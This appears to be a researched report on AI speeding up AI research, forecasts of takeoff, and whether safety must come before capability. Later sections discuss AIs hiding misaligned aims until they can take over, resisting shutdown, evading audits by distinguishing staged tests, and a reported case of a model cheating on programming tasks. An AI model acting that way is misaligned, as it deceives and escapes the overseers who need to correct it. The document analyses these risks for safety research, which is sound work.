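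Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing how strongly the outcome depended on efficiency. None of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. In the central case, lowering the returns on efficiency by only about 6% would prevent an explosion.

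The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also cannot represent well an AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's calculation begins after AI has taken over the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the work. It multiplies three numbers:

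1. the returns to research;
2. the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable;
3. the increase in capability when software improves.

If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold improvement in software. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to have become 15% more productive after switching to it.

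The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after its models had gained 16 points. Even if AI had contributed nothing at the start, this works out to 9% a point and a loop strength of 0.56. The true value is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research depends on computing as well as staff.

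Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more skeptical and calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. On the chart, Naam credits the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which can produce the same range without relying on what staff say about their own productivity.

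The second method starts from research budgets. Studies of earlier models imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of an AI. How much that adds to research depends on the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. If the share is 10%, each point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3%, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. The table shows how the loop's strength changes with the share.

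| Share of research spending on running AI | Strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Strength if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20–0.41 |
| 25% | 0.24–0.49 | 0.51–1.02 |
| 50% | 0.49–0.98 | 1.02–2.04 |

Whether AI research would keep speeding up therefore depends on the share of spending that goes to AI labor and the speed of algorithmic progress. No company has published that share, but it is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold. At tenfold, the speedup would sustain itself at a company that spent half its research budget on AI labor.

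Two other inputs could weaken the loop again. Resources for research may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, partly because of the new AI labor. If algorithms aren't improving correspondingly faster, the returns to research are below 1. Better software may also raise capability less than the model assumes. The comparison within Llama families gives about 4 index points for a 2.7-fold improvement, instead of 6.5. Using the lower number would reduce every figure in the table by almost 40%.

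Naam's calculation is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion has already begun, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once AI did nearly all the research. AI's contribution has probably risen steeply, so an average over the past two years understates what AI contributes now. On the model's central assumptions, the feedback loop would be strong enough for an explosion if AI doubled research effort over a gain of about four and a half points, which the best AI systems have recently achieved in about four months. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and expects extremely rapid progress even without an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, questions whether discussions of AI safety should focus on an explosion at all.

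Better measurements would narrow the disagreement, although *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows they can't fully resolve it. The loop may be too weak now but strengthen as AI takes over more tasks, or it may be strong enough now but weaken as the easy gains run out. Companies could make forecasts much more reliable by publishing how much they spend on AI labor, how quickly their models become more efficient, and how long they take to train each new generation.

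## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine many of the figures that AI companies normally keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. The assessment used better data than any earlier outside study of the question, but Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the important evidence.

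### What METR measured

METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR did not test the unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

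The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and ruled out the possibility that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. Public models alone would have left that possibility open.

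The true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval, which Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index spaces out easy and hard tasks. When METR varied its assumptions about this spacing, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which would mean about 17 months of progress in a year instead of 23. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

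Most of METR's team settled on an estimate of about twice the old pace, but they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Even on these tasks, further progress is harder to see because the best models now get most of the questions right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

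The judgment also rests on evidence that readers cannot check. Anthropic removed more than half of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR could at least disclose which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Its judgment still deserves some weight because it took no payment and kept control of its conclusions.

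### Anthropic's warning thresholds

METR's work also revealed a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it published. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

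METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had also criticized the previous report, from February 2026. It accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought this was happening.

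Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic already has. That is a reasonable reading, but METR compared the new pace with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, which would give a smaller increase.

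### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, and guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. Anthropic employees disagreed with each other about how much AI contributed. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

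The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Progress among the best models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents were not yet good enough.

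This objection is serious because it explains both the size and the timing of the change without assuming that AI helped. METR's explanation also has trouble accounting for OpenAI, whose researchers use coding agents heavily too. If the agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, but according to nostalgebraist, each company has sped up only once. METR can reply that it saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current increase. Outsiders can't tell how well that data answers the objection.

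A single jump may also explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump when Mythos appeared and a faster trend afterwards. This fits the data quite well and makes the later pace about 1.6 times the earlier one. dprkay suspects that the true increase was closer to a factor of 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached a factor of two only recently. Only the faster trend suggests that research has sped up, because a larger model family can produce a one-time jump.

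### How much faster researchers work

Researchers can also measure how AI affects individual people. METR's first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. METR began a second experiment that August, but many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably makes the measured benefit too low, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to decline. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

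There is no reliable experiment, so most of the evidence is self-reported. In a survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, although they thought it made them three times as fast. These estimates can differ because people use some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective figure: its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate the effect on research as a whole. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. If AI writes longer programs than people do, the true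 gain is smaller.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji in a chat channel, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure would not mean that Anthropic's models improved 12 times as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to finish.

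Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a clearer way to ask how much AI speeds up employees' work. Suppose employees could either keep their AI or work without it and get four hours' work done in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. If they would find both options equally good, AI has made their labor four times as fast. The essay considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had sped up labor that much. People who report that AI makes them four times as productive may be thinking only of coding.

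### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra instead works backwards from the pace of progress. If AI has doubled that pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold, about tenfold, because their labor is only one of the things progress depends on.

| Step | Assumption | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | AI caused roughly the whole increase | 2× |
| Better software | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2–3× |
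| Research labor at first | Labor and computing for experiments matter equally | 4–9× |
| Research labor today | New ideas have become harder to find | About 10× |

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose progress doubles from one unit a year to two, and compute and algorithms each used to supply half a unit. Compute still supplies half a unit, so algorithms must supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of a unit, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

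The next step concerns how researchers find better algorithms. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which research output is the square root of labor multiplied by computing for experiments:

research output = √(labor × computing).

With computing unchanged, doubling output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the new pace, each further improvement takes more work. Cotra therefore raises the estimated increase in labor to about tenfold. This means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is different from having ten assistants, who would duplicate some of one another's work and need time to coordinate.

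The calculation is useful, but its result is very sensitive to the inputs. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, the same formulas give a 2- to 3-fold increase in labor if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the lower figure METR finds plausible, and a 16- to 25-fold increase if it is three times the old one. The result also depends on weighting labor and computing equally. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, equal weights mean that labor must have risen about sixfold. Labor would have to have risen 21-fold if it counted for 30% of research, and less than fourfold if it counted for 70%.

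Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but agreement between a rough formula and an emoji poll is weak evidence. The calculation also can't show that AI caused the speed-up, because it assumes that AI did. If reasoning models or a larger model family caused much of the increase, the implied gain in labor would be far smaller.

If METR is right about the cause, though, its result weakens the objection that AI researchers would be useless without more chips for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic model, research needs labor and large experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labor soon stops helping. A doubling due mainly to AI labor would mean Anthropic had not yet reached that point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

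### Other evidence of AI's contribution

METR's interviews suggest that nearly all of AI's speedup of research so far comes from helping people rather than from doing research alone. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, though employees described early signs that it soon might.

Automatic tests can make AI's unaided work look better than it is. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Counting only the passes would therefore have made the amount of usable work look about twice as large as it was. Agents might do better with feedback from people, but the results would no longer measure their unaided work.

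Researchers can also look for a speed-up in public discoveries, without relying on companies' private data. In a study METR published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records are a poor measure of progress at AI companies, which keep many of their best training methods secret. They are also hard to compare across years, because a hundred minor results may matter less than one major one.

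### How forecasts moved

METR's assessment surprised even people who expected AI to speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 weeks earlier.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts the most publicly. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was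 below 4% in their model, even with the settings preferred by Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows the methods behind these forecasts.

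| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

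Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but the methods are not independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and each assumes either that a recent trend will continue or that a model that had just failed is still broadly right. The paper acknowledges that the reason for this failure is unsettled.

The method that gives February 2027 also treats the 1.7 speed-up as certain. Suppose someone gave such a speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, and METR's report was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The chance should then rise to about 29%, which is much higher but far from certain. The forecasters can reply that the 4% was too low, and they also had other evidence. But if they doubt the model that produced the 4%, they also have reason to doubt the dates it produces now.

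Patel's forecast changed almost as much. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Besides METR's assessment, he cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 within one summer. Spending can't keep rising that fast, though falling prices would let researchers get more work for the same money.

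Patel's main argument is a comparison with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a problem that carried a million-dollar prize. Critics reply that AI proves theorems but seldom asks new questions or creates new theories. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little whether anyone understands them. Many advances also combine existing ideas, and he argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

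In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a critic who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but he expects them to become very good at AI research first and then use that ability to build much more general systems. This answers the objection only if AI research is unusually easy for AI to learn.

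Another critic, Cindy Wu, doubts that it is. To improve AI automatically, researchers need a score that rises only when the AI gets better, and Wu thinks that finding such scores is most of the work. Patel suggests measuring a model's error in predicting unseen text, or how fast it masters a new video game. He adds that methods developed for one task often help with many others, as happened with the transformer, which was invented for translation. Patel's measures are good, but researchers can't tell from a lower prediction error which abilities a model will gain.

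Critics also argue that AI needs new data from experts in each field. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. An AI could learn to do both without being an expert in medicine or law. But the comparison covered only pretraining, and reinforcement learning on professional work may still need experts to set and grade the tasks.

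The change in Christiano's forecast is partly consistent with his original argument. He had expected weaker AI to speed up research before any AI could do it alone, which is what METR describes. But he had also expected weaker AI to transform the economy first. According to Mowshowitz, he now thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months, which would leave little time for that transformation. If a one-year doubling of the world economy began in 2027, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition.

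### Whether the speed-up will compound

METR measured a rise in benchmark scores. The 80% share attributed to AI is a judgment about the cause, the tenfold increase in labor is a calculation that depends on that judgment, and the dates in 2027 are extrapolations. The dates matter most for takeoff, because one doubling of the pace could be followed by very different futures.

If AI progress stays at twice the old rate, what used to be ten years of progress will take five. If the pace doubles every year from now on, the same progress will take a little over two years. METR's main analysis fits one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after, so it shows that the pace has risen but not whether it is still rising.

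To estimate whether the pace is still rising, Lifland and colleagues also tried assuming that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, before the 1.7 in November. Even if both figures are right, they are compatible with very different forecasts. The pace rose by a factor of about 1.4 in six months, and if it keeps rising by that factor every six months, it will reach 3.4 times the old rate in November 2027. But AI's extra contribution rose from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5, and if that growth continues instead, the pace will reach 9.6 times the old rate by the same date. The two figures don't favor either projection, and the gains could also level off once AI has taken over the work it does best.

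A faster pace also doesn't show how far AI still has to go. If AI lacks only a little judgment, progressing twice as fast on well-specified tasks could lead to a superhuman AI researcher within a year. It could take much longer if AI still needs to learn to invent methods or choose research directions, skills that improve more slowly or that benchmarks don't measure.

More data would help, but it may come too late. METR needed about a year of scores to detect the present speed-up, and even then it could not tell whether the pace had risen by half or nearly tripled. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will be able to take over AI research before METR can collect another year of scores.

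## Whether safety has to come before capability

Engineers usually make a product safe by finding its faults and correcting them. People who think AI must be safe before it is highly capable argue that this method will stop working at some point. Their argument has three premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims could prevent people from correcting it.
2. Tests on weaker AIs may not predict how the more capable one will behave.
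3. Developers may have no time for repairs between the weaker AI and the more capable one.

If all three are true, the AI must already have acceptable aims, or limits it can't remove, by the time it could resist correction. Its developers must also have good reasons to believe this without giving it real power and seeing what happens.

Takeoff speed mainly affects how much time developers have to fix problems. It also affects how useful their tests are, because in a fast takeoff the AI they are running may be much more capable than the last one they tested thoroughly. It has the least effect on whether a capable AI could resist correction, since a slow takeoff eventually produces an equally capable AI.

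### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. They can learn from earlier failures, but a failure on that try would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The danger he sees is that they have to do it without that textbook and without a second attempt.

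An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that one small group's failure is weak evidence that no such formula exists. But he agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful AIs with the wrong aims were already running.

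The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), defines the critical point as the first time AIs would succeed if they tried to take over the world. A single AI might be able to do this alone, or several might have to coordinate. Many AIs might also leave people powerless by each seizing some power without a common plan, either at about the same time or over a longer period. Carlsmith thinks we should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI. This would be easier in a slow takeoff, when one AI is less likely to get far ahead. But if people rely on other powerful AIs to stop a single AI, those AIs might be able to take over together.

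A first attempt isn't always dangerous, even if failure would be fatal. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison, but the chance of that is tiny. Carlsmith also points out that people landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after practicing in similar conditions where mistakes were less serious. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can practice in conditions similar enough to the ones that matter.

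### Whether practice on weaker AIs is a good guide

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, think the most important test of an AI is how it behaves when people can't stop it, and that nobody can run this test safely. Their example, quoted in the debate under a review of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is of someone who is considering making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. As a test, Bob first becomes the mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but this proves little because the townspeople could still overpower him. An AI may likewise behave well only until people can no longer stop it.

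Holden Karnofsky describes further problems in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. An AI may hide its bad behavior from tests, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping. It may also be too weak to show the behavior that researchers want to study, just as mice are a poor guide to some human diseases. Even if developers solved these problems for human-level AIs, they would have no experience with anything far more capable.

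Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that there will be many Bobs, because developers release one generation of AI after another and give each more responsibility. It is as if Bob became the real mayor of a town, then governor of a province, and only much later ruler of the country. If the AIs had the wrong aims, Barak would expect increasingly large failures along the way, because avoiding them would require every generation to hide its intentions perfectly while doing nothing else perfectly.

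Christiano similarly argues that developers will keep training AI as its abilities rise, so its good behavior never has to last through one huge jump in ability. Yudkowsky answers that small steps don't remove the difference between an AI that can't take over and one that can. Small steps do give developers more recent evidence, from a system more like the next one. But at one of those steps, takeover becomes possible for the first time, and an AI that wanted power would have had good reason to behave well until then.

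Barak is probably right that developers will see failures before then, but they also have to understand and fix the causes. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the *Titan*, a tourist submersible that imploded in 2023 on a dive to the *Titanic*. Its hull had made a loud bang on a dive the year before, but the operator kept using the submersible. AI developers might similarly train away each alarming behavior they notice without changing the aim that caused it.

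Yudkowsky also thinks many faults will appear too late for practice to help. He guesses that AIs will start deceiving their developers about halfway through the order in which alignment problems appear, so about half the problems would first appear in AIs that already hide things. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance, for example by deliberately producing it in weak models. If they learn to prevent it, they can observe the later problems as they arise. This is a good answer if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff several new problems could arrive together, before researchers had solved the first.

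Yudkowsky accepts human evolution as the only example of a simple process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favored people who had many surviving children, but people later invented contraception and used it to have fewer. He concludes that abilities carry over to new conditions better than aims do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) replies that most people still want children, usually their own, so much of the original aim survived. Christiano prefers to compare AI development to animal breeding, because developers, like breeders, can choose the traits they want. He thinks careful breeding for friendliness would probably work throughout the present range of human ability but might fail somewhere far beyond it. These comparisons make it plausible that aims would partly carry over, but they don't show how far.

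### Help from weaker AIs

Developers could use AI to get more safety work done in the time they have. Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has now roughly reached that point, though outsiders can't tell whether safety research has sped up as much. Christiano adds that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field, so people could verify solutions they could not have found.

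*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a chain in which each AI helps to align a slightly more capable successor. The first AI would only have to be trustworthy on research tasks that take a person about a year. Many copies of it could then share the work of checking a successor that does two-year tasks. They could also test the successor by having it predict past events whose outcomes only the checkers can see.

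Small risks would add up along such a chain. A commenter on the essay supposes that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. It would then have an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 49% chance of surviving 35. If developers caught and repaired half the failures at each step, the chance for 35 steps would rise to 70%. The real risks probably wouldn't be equal or independent, since one undetected fault could affect every later AI.

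The same commenter objects that different levels of ability bring different problems. An AI that has stopped making up facts isn't necessarily better at detecting flattery in its successor. The chain also has to start with a trustworthy AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of solving alignment would have to surpass the best human researchers, which would make it too dangerous to trust before anyone had solved alignment. The essay answers that AIs doing year-long projects don't need to be geniuses, and that their work would resemble their training tasks. This answer is reasonable for the first few successors, but the work would become less and less like anything people had checked.

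In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak doubts that developers will have a separate period in which to use such AIs, because he expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the wide use of powerful AI. He would therefore reserve a large, fixed share of computing power for safety at every stage. Some safety work has to come early in any case. For example, finding a flaw in a program is of little use if its maker has no secure way to send out the fix.

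### Several imperfect safeguards

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) offers a way for developers to recover from a failed attempt at alignment. The name refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Audit it several times during this process, using many different methods, such as studying its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behavior.
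3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause.
4. Go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.
5. When the warning signs stop, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected this by changing the training. Anthropic thinks half a dozen well-made safeguards should be enough for an AI at about the level of a human expert. To evade them all, the AI would have to keep any sign of its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal activity, and distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones.

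How much protection this gives depends on how independent the safeguards are and how often training goes wrong. Suppose each of six tests catches half of all misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If the tests are independent, one misaligned model in 64 passes all six. If they share a weakness, perhaps one in ten does. The table gives the share of approved models that would be misaligned.

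| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Independent tests | Tests with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 12% | 47% |

The tests work well if alignment usually succeeds, but much less well if it usually fails. Repeating the loop can also weaken them, because developers keep changing the training until a model passes, and that model may only be good at evading the tests. Anthropic thinks developers with an excellent set of safeguards might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three safeguards, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

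The proposal is a good answer to the claim that developers must align a human-level AI at the first attempt, but it doesn't extend to superintelligence. Anthropic expects the safeguards to start failing when AI becomes much better than people at reasoning about safety, since it might find ways past them that no human tester had imagined. Anthropic hopes that by then aligned human-level AIs will be doing much of the safety research. The loop also takes time, because each return to an earlier version may throw away expensive training. Developers would need the safeguards ready before the AI, and competitors would have to leave them time to use the safeguards.

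### An AI that stayed at human level

Suppose a human-level AI could never become more capable, as the comparison with human IQ might suggest. Developers could then study it for years, giving it small responsibilities before large ones and waiting for rare faults to appear. If it did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, they would see this about ten times in a million tasks and could try to correct it. Safety from the start would be useful, but developers could fix most faults later. They would still have to limit the number of copies, because hundreds of thousands of human-level AIs might together do what one could not.

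Now suppose developers can train a larger version. It would have different parameters, so the smaller system's years of good behavior would be evidence about it only to the extent that safety carries over. Developers would also have to test the larger version during training, in case it passed through the human range as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did.

If the AI can build its successor, its own aims matter more. It could pass on its faults by mistake, or give the successor aims that serve the AI better than they serve people. It could do either even if its own ability never changed. To keep the advantages of a fixed AI, developers would therefore have to stop it from doing AI research, which is some of the work they most want it to do.

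Other companies might not wait either. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. But even a limited period of study could be valuable. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimates that three years of work with near-human AI would reduce the chance of an AI takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

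### Takeoff speed and carry-over together

Whether safety has to come first depends on how fast takeoff is and whether safety carries over to more capable versions of the AI. The table shows what building safety in from the start would achieve in each case.

| | Safety carries over | Safety does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Helpful. Developers could also add it later, while people can still correct the AI. | Insufficient. Each more capable version needs new safety work, but there is time to do it. |
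| **Fast takeoff** | Necessary. There is no time to add it later, but what developers build in at the start lasts. | Insufficient. The protection fails during takeoff, and there is no time to replace it. |

Building safety in early makes the most difference when takeoff is fast and safety carries over from one version to the next. If it doesn't carry over, time matters more. In a slow takeoff, developers could still succeed by waiting to build each new version until they had made the last one safe and had good reason to trust their methods for the next. In a fast takeoff, they would have to slow it down or not start it.

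The real situation will probably lie between these four cases. For example, an AI might keep following instructions as it becomes more capable but stop being honest about its mistakes. Faults can also carry over to later versions, so even in a slow takeoff it is better to correct them before they do. Developers don't know in advance which case they are in. Testing whether a safety method still works after each increase in scale would give them some evidence, but no test on a controllable AI can fully show how it would behave if humans could no longer control it.

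### Designing afresh or improving a tested system

Yudkowsky doubts that developers can reach a safe superintelligence by improving today's methods. He compares these methods to the sigmoid, a formula that early neural networks used for decades to compute each artificial neuron's output. Researchers later found that a much simpler formula, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. Safety may similarly depend on simple, robust ideas that nobody has found yet. The commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a related comparison with computer security, where programmers fix holes but keep adding features that create new ones.

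*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that a new design could be safe the first time people use it, just as engineers with good blueprints don't have to build the same bridge a hundred times. The essay adds that strict limits on a weak system can still hold for a stronger one, since AlphaGo became far better than people at Go without starting to play chess. But engineers can trust a blueprint because they know how steel behaves under a load, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. A general AI also isn't confined to a single game, as AlphaGo was.

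The main advantage of improving an existing system is that developers already know many of its faults. Barak expects future AIs to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons from one generation remain useful for the next. Such experience takes a long time to build. In aviation, deaths per passenger-kilometer took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. A company that started again with a new kind of AI would lose some of this experience and might have only a few years to replace it.

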